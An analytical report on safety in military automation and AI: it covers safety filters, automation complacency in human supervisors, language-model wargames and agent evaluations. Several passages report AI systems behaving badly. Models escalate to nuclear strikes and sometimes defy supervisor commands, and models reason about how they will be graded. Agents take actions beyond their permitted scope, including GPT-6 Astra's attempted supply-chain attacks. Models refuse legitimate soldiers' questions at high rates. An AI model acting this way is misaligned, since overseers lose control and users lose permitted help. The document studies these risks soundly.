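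The argument is convincing as long as the safety layer works perfectly. If the layer can fail, a more aggressive controller will still make the aircraft more dangerous. Suppose a layer misses one needed intervention in 10,000, with each miss independent of the others. A controller that needs one intervention per run will have an unprotected moment in 0.01% of runs. A controller that needs 242, like the fast docking controllers, will have at least one such moment in about 2.4% of runs. An assessor should therefore count interventions for each new version of the controller, even if the layer hasn't changed.

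Sensor errors can make a safety layer fail. If a faulty navigation unit gives the wrong attitude, a recovery manoeuvre could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Engineers can design the layer to check whether readings are plausible and block the manoeuvre when they aren't, but this leaves the aircraft unprotected until the sensor recovers.

The layer also relies on a mathematical model of the aircraft. If the drone at the bridge carries a heavy load and brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, it needs 50 metres to stop, and a filter that allows only 40 will let it hit the pier. Engineers can design for the worst wind, load and damage they consider possible, but this shrinks the safe set and makes the filter intervene more often in ordinary conditions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the real aircraft differs significantly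 from the model.

With several aircraft, the calculation becomes much harder. Twenty drones form 190 pairs that could collide, and a turn that saves one pair may endanger another. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for finding safe sets generally don't scale well to complex systems. They describe a successful case, the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders upload code to control small robots and a safety filter prevents collisions. But the robots move simply in a 12-by-14-foot arena, and cameras track them all. Drones in combat have less reliable information, and some of the other aircraft may be trying to hit them.

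Nobody can write down a suitable safe set for target identification. A filter can compare a distance with a 300-metre limit, but it has no similar measurement for distinguishing a missile launcher from a bus. It would need its own recognition software, which could make the same mistake as the main system. Engineers can still enforce limits based on position, such as a ban on firing near a hospital, but this doesn't protect an ambulance outside that area. Choosing a backup action is also difficult. A drone can usually hold its fire when a vehicle's identity is uncertain, but an air-defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile through to the people it is supposed to protect.

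## Experiments with people who supervise automation

Armed forces usually rely on a person to check whether software has correctly told a missile launcher from a bus, because no simple filter can do it. The person has to notice when the software is wrong and then overrule it or take over. Psychologists have long suspected that people do this worst when the automation performs well.

Part of the reason is that pilots get almost no practice in recognising failures when the software rarely fails. The drones in the earlier example met 0.02 critical situations per mission, and the old software failed in 10% of them. A pilot who flies 100 missions a year would see one failure about every five years. The upgraded software fails in 4% of critical situations, so the same pilot would see one every twelve and a half years. Every uneventful mission also makes checking seem less necessary.

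### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of the problem. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

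Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched the process for years may handle it like a novice. The European Defence Agency's example of pilots who forget how to land illustrates the same problem. The problem is worse because operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the task is harder than normal.

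The operator also needs to know what the system is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A drone pilot who has four seconds to avoid a glider doesn't have time to get a feel for the situation.

People also have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

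Even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. If engineers installed it because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She argued from other people's studies and her knowledge of industrial plants, and her paper includes no experiment of her own.

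### Faults that the software missed

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured the loss of attention directly. Forty people worked in a simulated cockpit for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while software monitored the gauges for faults. The study tested how often they caught faults that the software missed.

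An earlier report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes in detail an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to see that a pointer had drifted and press a key. For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both halves, which differed mainly in whether reliability stayed constant.

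In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automation's misses they caught. In all eleven later blocks, the group with constant automation caught significantly fewer. The group with varying automation caught more than 80% after the fourth block, and did not steer or manage fuel measurably worse than the other group.

The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had worked with constant automation then improved but still did not catch up. They had detected faults well by hand during practice, so they had probably lost the habit of checking for faults rather than the ability to detect them.

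Parasuraman and colleagues found that complacency appeared only when people had other work competing for their attention, as they generally do in a cockpit or a command post. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected the software's misses very efficiently, however reliable the software was, so boredom doesn't explain the complacency. People who have to divide their attention look less at whatever seems to be working without their help.

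The experiment is weaker evidence that *better* automation makes people less careful. In the Navy report, people whose software always caught 14 faults did no worse at finding the faults it missed than people whose software always caught 9. With only about six people in each group, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, and even the better software was far less reliable than most aircraft equipment. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could also limit performance with automation that is at least 99% reliable, but they didn't test this.

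In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further and infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They rely on a review in which people made more errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But the two kinds of automation differed in both average accuracy and constancy, and the Navy experiment suggests that constancy may matter more.

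### Doing more and failing less

The degree of automation is how much of a job the machine does. The machine may only gather information, or it may also interpret the information, choose an action and carry it out. Reliability is how often the machine does its part correctly. A smoke alarm has a low degree of automation and can be very reliable, while an experimental drone may select and attack targets by itself and often be wrong. The improvement described in PER-04 could raise either one. A lower failure rate raises reliability, and a new function or more autonomy raises the degree of automation.

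Researchers have pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated rank correlations on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
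| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt after it failed. The results for workload and awareness were less consistent. Six experiments found that more automation reduced workload and two found that it increased workload, with the average effect just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two experiments found better awareness with more automation, and five found worse awareness. Two of the 18 experiments found no effect on any measure they reported.

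The largest losses seemed to occur when the machine went from interpreting information to choosing the action. In the experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure appears to come from only two experiments. The correlations also use ranks, which measure how consistently performance fell and not how far, so an assessor can't use them to estimate how many more accidents there would be.

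Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the pooled experiments met reasonable selection criteria, but they doubt that such data can predict performance in complex work, where the behaviour of the whole system is hard to foresee. This is a fair objection to applying the figures to an air-defence crew, but the crew may still be affected, since complex work also gives people more tasks that compete for attention.

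Evidence from cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload when the car did part of the driving, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Advice on friend and enemy

The user of a decision aid may follow its advice when it is wrong, whereas the supervisor of a monitoring system may fail to notice that it has missed something. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied the problem with decision aids in a military setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

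The participants learned three distinguishing features of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, they received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

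People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The low rate among experts is less certain than the rise at lower levels of AI background. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale of AI background, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. The estimate for experts therefore depends on few people and on the shape of the statistical model. Changing an answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

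In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of the recommendations and the civilians after 23%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to them. Neither distinction significantly affected the civilians. The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may help.

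There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing. Suppose a person is right with probability $p$ and the advice is right half the time, independently of the person. When they disagree, the chance that the person is right is

$$\frac{p \times 0.5}{p \times 0.5 + (1-p) \times 0.5} = p$$

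If the practice scores carried over, a cadet who disagreed with the adviser would be right 77% of the time and should normally keep their answer, while a civilian would be right 52% of the time and would lose almost nothing by switching. The participants didn't know how accurate the advice was, but the practice rounds had shown them how well they did on their own. Someone who can hardly do the task has good reason to listen to a supposedly well-tested adviser, yet the researchers count doing so as automation bias when the adviser is wrong.

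The comparison has other weaknesses. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed it. Nobody in either group faced real consequences for shooting at the wrong aircraft. Still, the cadets' response to the description of testing is encouraging because it shows that at least some future officers pay more attention to evidence of quality than to the word "AI".

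### Remedies for lost vigilance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines cases that include Army and Navy air-defence incidents, and recommends better training, design and procedures. The experiments in this section support some versions of this advice more than others.

Warnings alone are probably not enough. Everyone in the Navy experiment had been told that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed, but those whose software had constant reliability still missed many faults. Repeated experience of software whose reliability changed did help. The experiment provided this by making the software worse half the time. No commander would accept that in combat, but instructors can do it in a simulator at no risk. It isn't known how long the benefit would last once the trainees returned to equipment that almost never fails. None of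 the 18 pooled experiments included an automation failure in training, so they provide no evidence on this.

Bainbridge opposed introducing artificial failures into the working system because operators would stop trusting it. She also pointed out that instructors can't simulate faults nobody has thought of, so operators need to learn general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to known faults.

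There is less evidence for displaying uncertainty. The West Point cadets responded to a description of how well tested their adviser was, but it described the adviser in general and did not indicate whether a particular recommendation was right. A confidence figure for each aircraft might work better if the software assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which many models do poorly. In the pooled experiments, the type of display made no detectable difference to how people coped with failures, although there were too few experiments to rule out a difference. According to Kahn and colleagues, the designs that work best make users check the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

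Adaptive automation hands tasks back and forth between person and machine as the workload changes. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple form of it in a separate experiment with 24 young adults. A task was manual for ten minutes, automatic for ten and then manual again, and the cycle ran four times. Automating one task usually improved performance on the others, though the benefit shrank with practice, and people did no worse when they got the task back. But the hand-overs followed a fixed timetable, so people knew roughly when to expect them, which is seldom true in an emergency. Ten minutes is also short compared with a surveillance flight of many hours.

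Regular practice without the system is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, time in a simulator. The simulator must be very realistic to train fast and accurate reactions. Practice is less certain to restore attention, as the last 20 minutes of the Navy experiment showed. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response instead of relying on the operator. She wrote that if such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, the system should not be built.

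Designers can also leave the final decision to the operator. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested this in a simulated weapon release. When the computer found and identified the target but the pilot decided whether to fire, the pilot responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. This fits the pooled experiments, in which choosing the action seemed to keep people prepared. But leaving the decision to the pilot takes time, and it involves little real choice if the pilot approves every target the computer proposes.

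### When the pair still improves

Even if none of these remedies works, a better machine with a less attentive supervisor can be safer than a worse machine with an alert one. Let $r$ be the share of dangers that the machine catches and $d$ the share of its misses that the person catches. The share that gets past both is

$$m = (1-r)(1-d)$$

In the Navy experiment, people caught about the same share of the software's misses whether it caught 9 or 14 of the 16 faults in each block. The more reliable software left them two faults instead of seven, so about 70% fewer faults got past both the software and the people. Within that range, more reliable software improved the joint result because it had no measurable effect on the supervisors' attention.

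If attention does fall, the result depends on how far it falls. The following numbers are invented and refer to 1,000 encounters between the drone and another aircraft.

| Software and pilot | Missed by the software | Caught by the pilot | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, alert pilot | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Better software, slightly less alert pilot | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Better software, much less alert pilot | 50 | 25 | 25 |
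| Much better software, pilot who never looks | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the software's misses fall by half, the share of them that the pilot overlooks can double, in this example from 20% to 40%, before the pair does worse. Once the software alone misses fewer aircraft than the old software and its pilot missed together, the new pair does better even if the pilot becomes too complacent to catch any of the software's misses. Moderate improvements are therefore the riskiest, because they may make the pilot relax while the software still needs the pilot's checks.

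This calculation assumes that the remaining misses are as easy for the pilot to catch as the old ones. They may well be harder, since a white glider against cloud is difficult for both software and people to spot. The calculation also leaves out complete breakdowns. Suppose that when the software is down and the pilot has to take over, the alert pilot with the old software catches 80% of dangerous aircraft, while the pilot with the much better software, who never looks, catches only 30%. If the software is down in 1% of encounters, the old pair misses about 22 aircraft in 1,000 and the new pair about 17. If it is down in 3%, the old pair misses about 25 and the new pair about 31. The two pairs miss the same number when the software is down in about 2% of encounters.

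In peacetime, engineers can estimate how often the software fails and keep the rate below that level, but in war the enemy can raise it by jamming the drone's sensors when an unprepared pilot would do the most harm.

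## Language models in simulated crises and agent tests

A pilot supervising collision-avoidance software can recognise a failure because the aircraft collide, but advice in a political crisis is harder to judge. A general-purpose language model can produce a plan for almost any situation, including many its developers never tested, and a competent plan may still start a war. If a reconnaissance drone crashes near a disputed border and the other side moves troops towards the wreck, a quick armed response might recover the drone. Waiting a day and telephoning the other government might be much safer, but it would count as poor performance if the task was to recover the drone.

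PER-04 links safety to better reactions in critical situations, but in a political crisis it may be best to react late or not at all. Researchers have used simulated crises, or wargames, to see whether language models show such restraint.

### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. The five models are now obsolete, but later researchers still compare their results with this study's.

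In each simulation, the same model played all eight nations, some of which wanted to change the world order while others wanted to keep it. Each day, the model wrote private reasoning for each nation and then chose up to three of 27 actions for it, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Nations could also send messages. Another language model summarised the consequences before the next day began. The researchers ran ten simulations from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

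They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level $x$ a score of

$$2^x - 4$$

De-escalation therefore scores −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's daily score is the sum over its actions. These are the results from the neutral starting point:

| Model | Violent actions, not nuclear | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per simulation | Average score |
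|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 | 19.1 |

The scores can mislead. GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, which averaged six per simulation. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions overall, and its milder ones added up. An assessor who relied on the score would have chosen the more violent model. The percentages can mislead too. Only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but that meant more than one nuclear action per simulation.

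No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 simulated days, and all of them built up their armed forces. In some runs the escalation score jumped by more than half in a day, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable way to predict these jumps.

GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5 and much less violent, as PER-04 would lead one to expect. But GPT-4-Base, which lacks the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose a nuclear action about once in every 14 actions. It generated the justification "We have it! Let's use it." for one attack. That training therefore probably accounted for much of GPT-4's restraint, although GPT-4-Base also received a shorter history of each simulation.

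### Models and national-security experts

Those figures have no human baseline. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) included one in *Human vs. Machine*, which gave the same wargame to 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, and to three models. In the game, an American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, the players recommend a response and decide how the navy may use a new AI weapon. They then learn that the president used the weapon and it misfired, causing Chinese casualties, and they have to plan what to do next. The designers made sure that no answer was clearly best.

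GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less by this measure. The models weren't always more aggressive than the experts. In the first move, all three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets.

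Experts who chose de-escalation in the first move switched to aggressive actions in the second 65% of the time. The figure was 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, was no closer to the experts than GPT-3.5.

Lamparth and colleagues also tested the effect of orders. The president's briefing listed three priorities: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. With these orders, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often than without them, while GPT-4 only became less inclined to hold fire, moving towards a looser rule on when to shoot. Neither change necessarily violated the orders, since avoiding escalation came last on the list. But a staff officer could hardly have predicted the difference between the models from reading the orders.

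Descriptions of the players had no detectable effect on how they behaved. Teams of "strict pacifists" acted like teams of "aggressive sociopaths", and the simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. Such a model would therefore not have let a commander rehearse against different kinds of opponent.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested much newer models in a two-sided nuclear crisis loosely based on the early Cold War. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once.

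On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a numerical value, up to 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. If a side chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulator would replace it with a more extreme one as an "accident". The opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

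At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened strategic strikes, which target the opponent's homeland, in 76%. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
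| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 8 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 6 of 12 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, while Gemini chose its only one deliberately. The simulator caused at least one accident in 86% of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, misreads this figure as the share of games in which the models went further than their own reasoning justified.

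The models never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved a concession. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Threats rarely led an opponent to de-escalate. After one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 18% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. In the nine games without one, it crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its appearances and lost all four of its matches against other models. In the twelve games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of its eight matches. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that all six wins would fall in those eight matches is about 3%. As Payne points out, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the change may not be due to deadlines alone. Still, a tester who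 had used only open-ended crises would have judged GPT-5.2 to be a cautious adviser.

In one game, the model held back for 18 turns. On the 19th, one turn from defeat, it chose a wide nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then escalated the campaign into all-out war.

GPT-5.2's opponents didn't predict such attacks. Claude forecast well in open-ended games, with an average error of 85 points on the scale. But when it was close to winning a game with a deadline, it interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. This error lost Claude the game when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike. As with the image classifiers, accuracy was good on average, but a large error occurred after conditions changed.

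A model's skill at this game did not reliably predict how safely it behaved. In matches without a deadline, the most restrained model lost every time, and Claude won all six of its matches by escalating to nuclear threats before its opponents did. But more dangerous models did not always perform better, since the model that deliberately chose all-out war had the worst record.

### Whether newer models escalate less

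The 95% in Payne's games and GPT-4's clean record in 2024 don't show that models are getting worse, because the games are too different to compare. Payne's games put two hostile nuclear powers in the middle of a crisis, whereas the 2024 games began in peacetime with eight nations. The 95% is also a share of games rather than a share of actions, as in the 2024 figure.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models newer than Rivera's, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. The results were similar. Stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that greater capability alone will make models restrained, although these models too are now well behind the best.

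The clearest finding is that models differ in when they escalate. GPT-5.2 waited for a deadline, Claude stopped at threats of strategic strikes, and Gemini was erratic throughout. The evidence doesn't show a steady rise in aggression either, so an assessor can't assume that one model's results hold for its successor and has to repeat the crisis tests for each version, with and without time pressure.

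Nobody has a good explanation for the escalation. Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, and that models learned this bias from the literature, but they haven't tested this. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame between two nuclear-armed states and also conclude, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, that the source is unknown.

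### Objections to the simulations

Critics can reasonably say that the set-up produces the results. In Payne's game, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would automatically lose territory, so it is less surprising that none did. The briefings also encouraged escalation. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning as a reason to press its advantage.

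Payne replies that each model played both sides and that the same briefings produced very different behaviour. This is a good answer to the charge that the briefings dictated every move, but it doesn't address the objection about territory, because all three models played under the same rule. The 95% figure is therefore best read as describing these models in a contest that rewards escalation.

Small changes in a question can also alter the advice. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models recommended escalation most often when they advised the United States or the United Kingdom. Some commonly recommended a threat of force when given three options instead of two. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt is in Japanese. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*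 (2026) cites earlier work in which rerunning the same crisis changed the decisions, so it repeats its questions and shuffles the order of the answers.

These findings make any single escalation rate less credible, but they are not reassuring about the models, because two officers who describe the same border incident in different words might receive different advice and not know why. Rivera and colleagues accept that their prompts probably affected the results, but add that real users will also give a model goals and a history.

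Another objection is that nothing is at stake in a game. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation. Newer models may be harder to convince. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. A model that suspects a test may act more cautiously or more recklessly than it would in a real crisis. The objection also applies to the human experts, who know that a wargame isn't real. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes, suspects that models may not understand stakes as people do. If he is right, raising the stakes wouldn't make them more careful.

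Nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, as Payne acknowledges. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use. (Scale AI has worked on military decision systems for the US government, so it has an interest in the subject.) The researchers reply that advice can also be dangerous. Rivera and colleagues expect that busy decision-makers may come to approve a model's proposals with little thought, which would be automation bias at the level of a government. Zhao thinks that very short timelines would strengthen the incentive to rely on AI. A deadline turned GPT-5.2 from the most restrained player into one that used nuclear weapons in every game, so leaders might rely on a model most when its earlier record is least useful for predicting its behavior.

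### Refused questions

Developers train most public models to refuse dangerous requests, but these refusals can put soldiers at risk. A soldier searching a road for bombs may need to know how insurgents usually hide them, and a model that refuses to discuss the subject leaves that soldier less prepared.

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that develops military language models, so they benefit if public models look unsuitable. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, and the team put them to 31 public models. These are some of the results:

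| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

In the remaining cases the models mostly changed the subject, gave only generalities or returned nothing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the questions, probably because of a filter outside the model.

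The veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate on this test overstates how often it would refuse soldiers' questions in general. The test also counts wrong answers as answers. Software searched each response for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only the responses that contained one to another model for judgement, so an evasion without such a phrase would count as an answer. Not all of EdgeRunner's own military models did better. One answered 63.7% of the questions, slightly fewer than DeepSeek R1, and another answered 3.0%.

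Greater capability didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 answered fewer questions than the older GPT-4.1, and Grok answered far fewer when it reasoned first. Safety measures conflict with performance here because a model's refusal to explain bomb-making protects the public but may endanger a soldier dealing with a roadside bomb.

A vague answer can be worse than an outright refusal, because it may look like all there is to know.

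Refusals are also a poor measure of restraint. GPT-5.2 declined nearly all of the veterans' questions, yet it used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's games with a deadline. A buyer can't assume that a model that refuses questions about explosives will be cautious about using military force, or that a model more willing to answer them will be reckless.

### Staying within the assignment

Language models increasingly work as agents that take actions through software tools. Whether an agent keeps to its assigned targets and methods matters to an armed force. The best evidence on this so far comes from computer security, because testers there can mark some systems as permitted targets and others as out of bounds.

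The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined 122 such runs from July 2026 and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope across 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 independent failures. OpenAI says nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the open internet, and the institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

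In another of the institute's evaluations, GPT-6 Astra tried to attack simulated open-source software projects outside its assignment, the security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company has broadly deployed and its first to reach the level of cybersecurity capability it calls Critical. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

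Other evidence is more encouraging. Recent agents broke far fewer rules in the customer-service tests by Rabanser and colleagues. Socket reports that Astra drew fewer warnings of misaligned behaviour overall, although warnings about searches for passwords and other credentials increased. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A more obedient agent can still do more damage if it is also more capable. Suppose an old agent departs from its assignment in 5% of missions and succeeds at what it then attempts a tenth of the time, so 0.5% of missions end in unauthorised harm. A new agent departs from its assignment in only 2% of missions but succeeds half the time, so 1% of missions end in unauthorised harm, double the old agent's rate.

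## The service record of collision avoidance and air defence

Agents that leave their assignment in a test harm nobody, so researchers have to estimate the damage the same behaviour would do in the field. Collision avoidance and air defence have a record of real lives saved and lost. Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried software that takes the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Since the 1980s, American air-defence crews have worked with computers that can fire missiles unless a person stops them. Both jobs require the right reaction within seconds, as in the situation PER-04 describes, but the fighter software has a far better record.

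### Pulling up at the last moment

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for instance after losing consciousness or their sense of direction. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) called this the leading cause of aircraft loss in the US Air Force. Cockpit warning systems already existed, but they gave so many needless warnings that pilots learned to ignore them or switched them off.

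A warning has to come early because the pilot needs time to react, whereas software can wait. If an aircraft dives at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$, and recovers along a circular arc with acceleration $a$, it loses a height of

$$h = \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\gamma)$$

An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 134 metres of height as it pulls out with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared. It also sinks 200 metres during the two seconds a pilot might take to react, so the pilot would need a warning at about 334 metres. Pilots often fly lower than that on purpose, so the warning would annoy them on many safe passes. An automatic recovery that starts at 134 metres would interrupt far fewer of those passes.

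Collision avoidance also depends on the aircraft's performance. An aircraft that could pull only half as hard would lose 268 metres of height, so the software would have to take over at twice the height and would interrupt more safe passes. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes the F-16's system as "aggressive and timely" because it makes an extremely agile manoeuvre at the last second.

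Hook, Prosser and Skoog (2017), in *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*, a patent for a related system, set out how such software works:

1. It gathers data on the aircraft's own state and calculates where the aircraft is heading.
2. It looks up the height of the terrain in a stored digital map.
3. It draws a profile of the ground under the predicted path.
4. It simulates avoidance manoeuvres ahead of the aircraft.
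5. It determines whether the aircraft needs one of them, and which.

On the F-16, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot (Aviation Today, 2018). This is run-time assurance with a human pilot in place of the learned controller.

The engineers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid hitting the ground. The FAA's *GCAS Introduction*, which describes an open version of the technology, explains that pilots turn off a system that keeps interfering, and then it protects nobody. Needless pull-ups can also distract or disorient a pilot. Suppose one system could prevent every collision but 30% of pilots switch it off in annoyance, while another prevents only 95% of collisions but every pilot leaves it on. The first prevents 70% of collisions across the fleet and the second 95%. By accepting less protection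 when the system is on, the engineers may well have prevented more collisions overall.

### Twelve pilots saved

Auto GCAS has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to an undated count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots.

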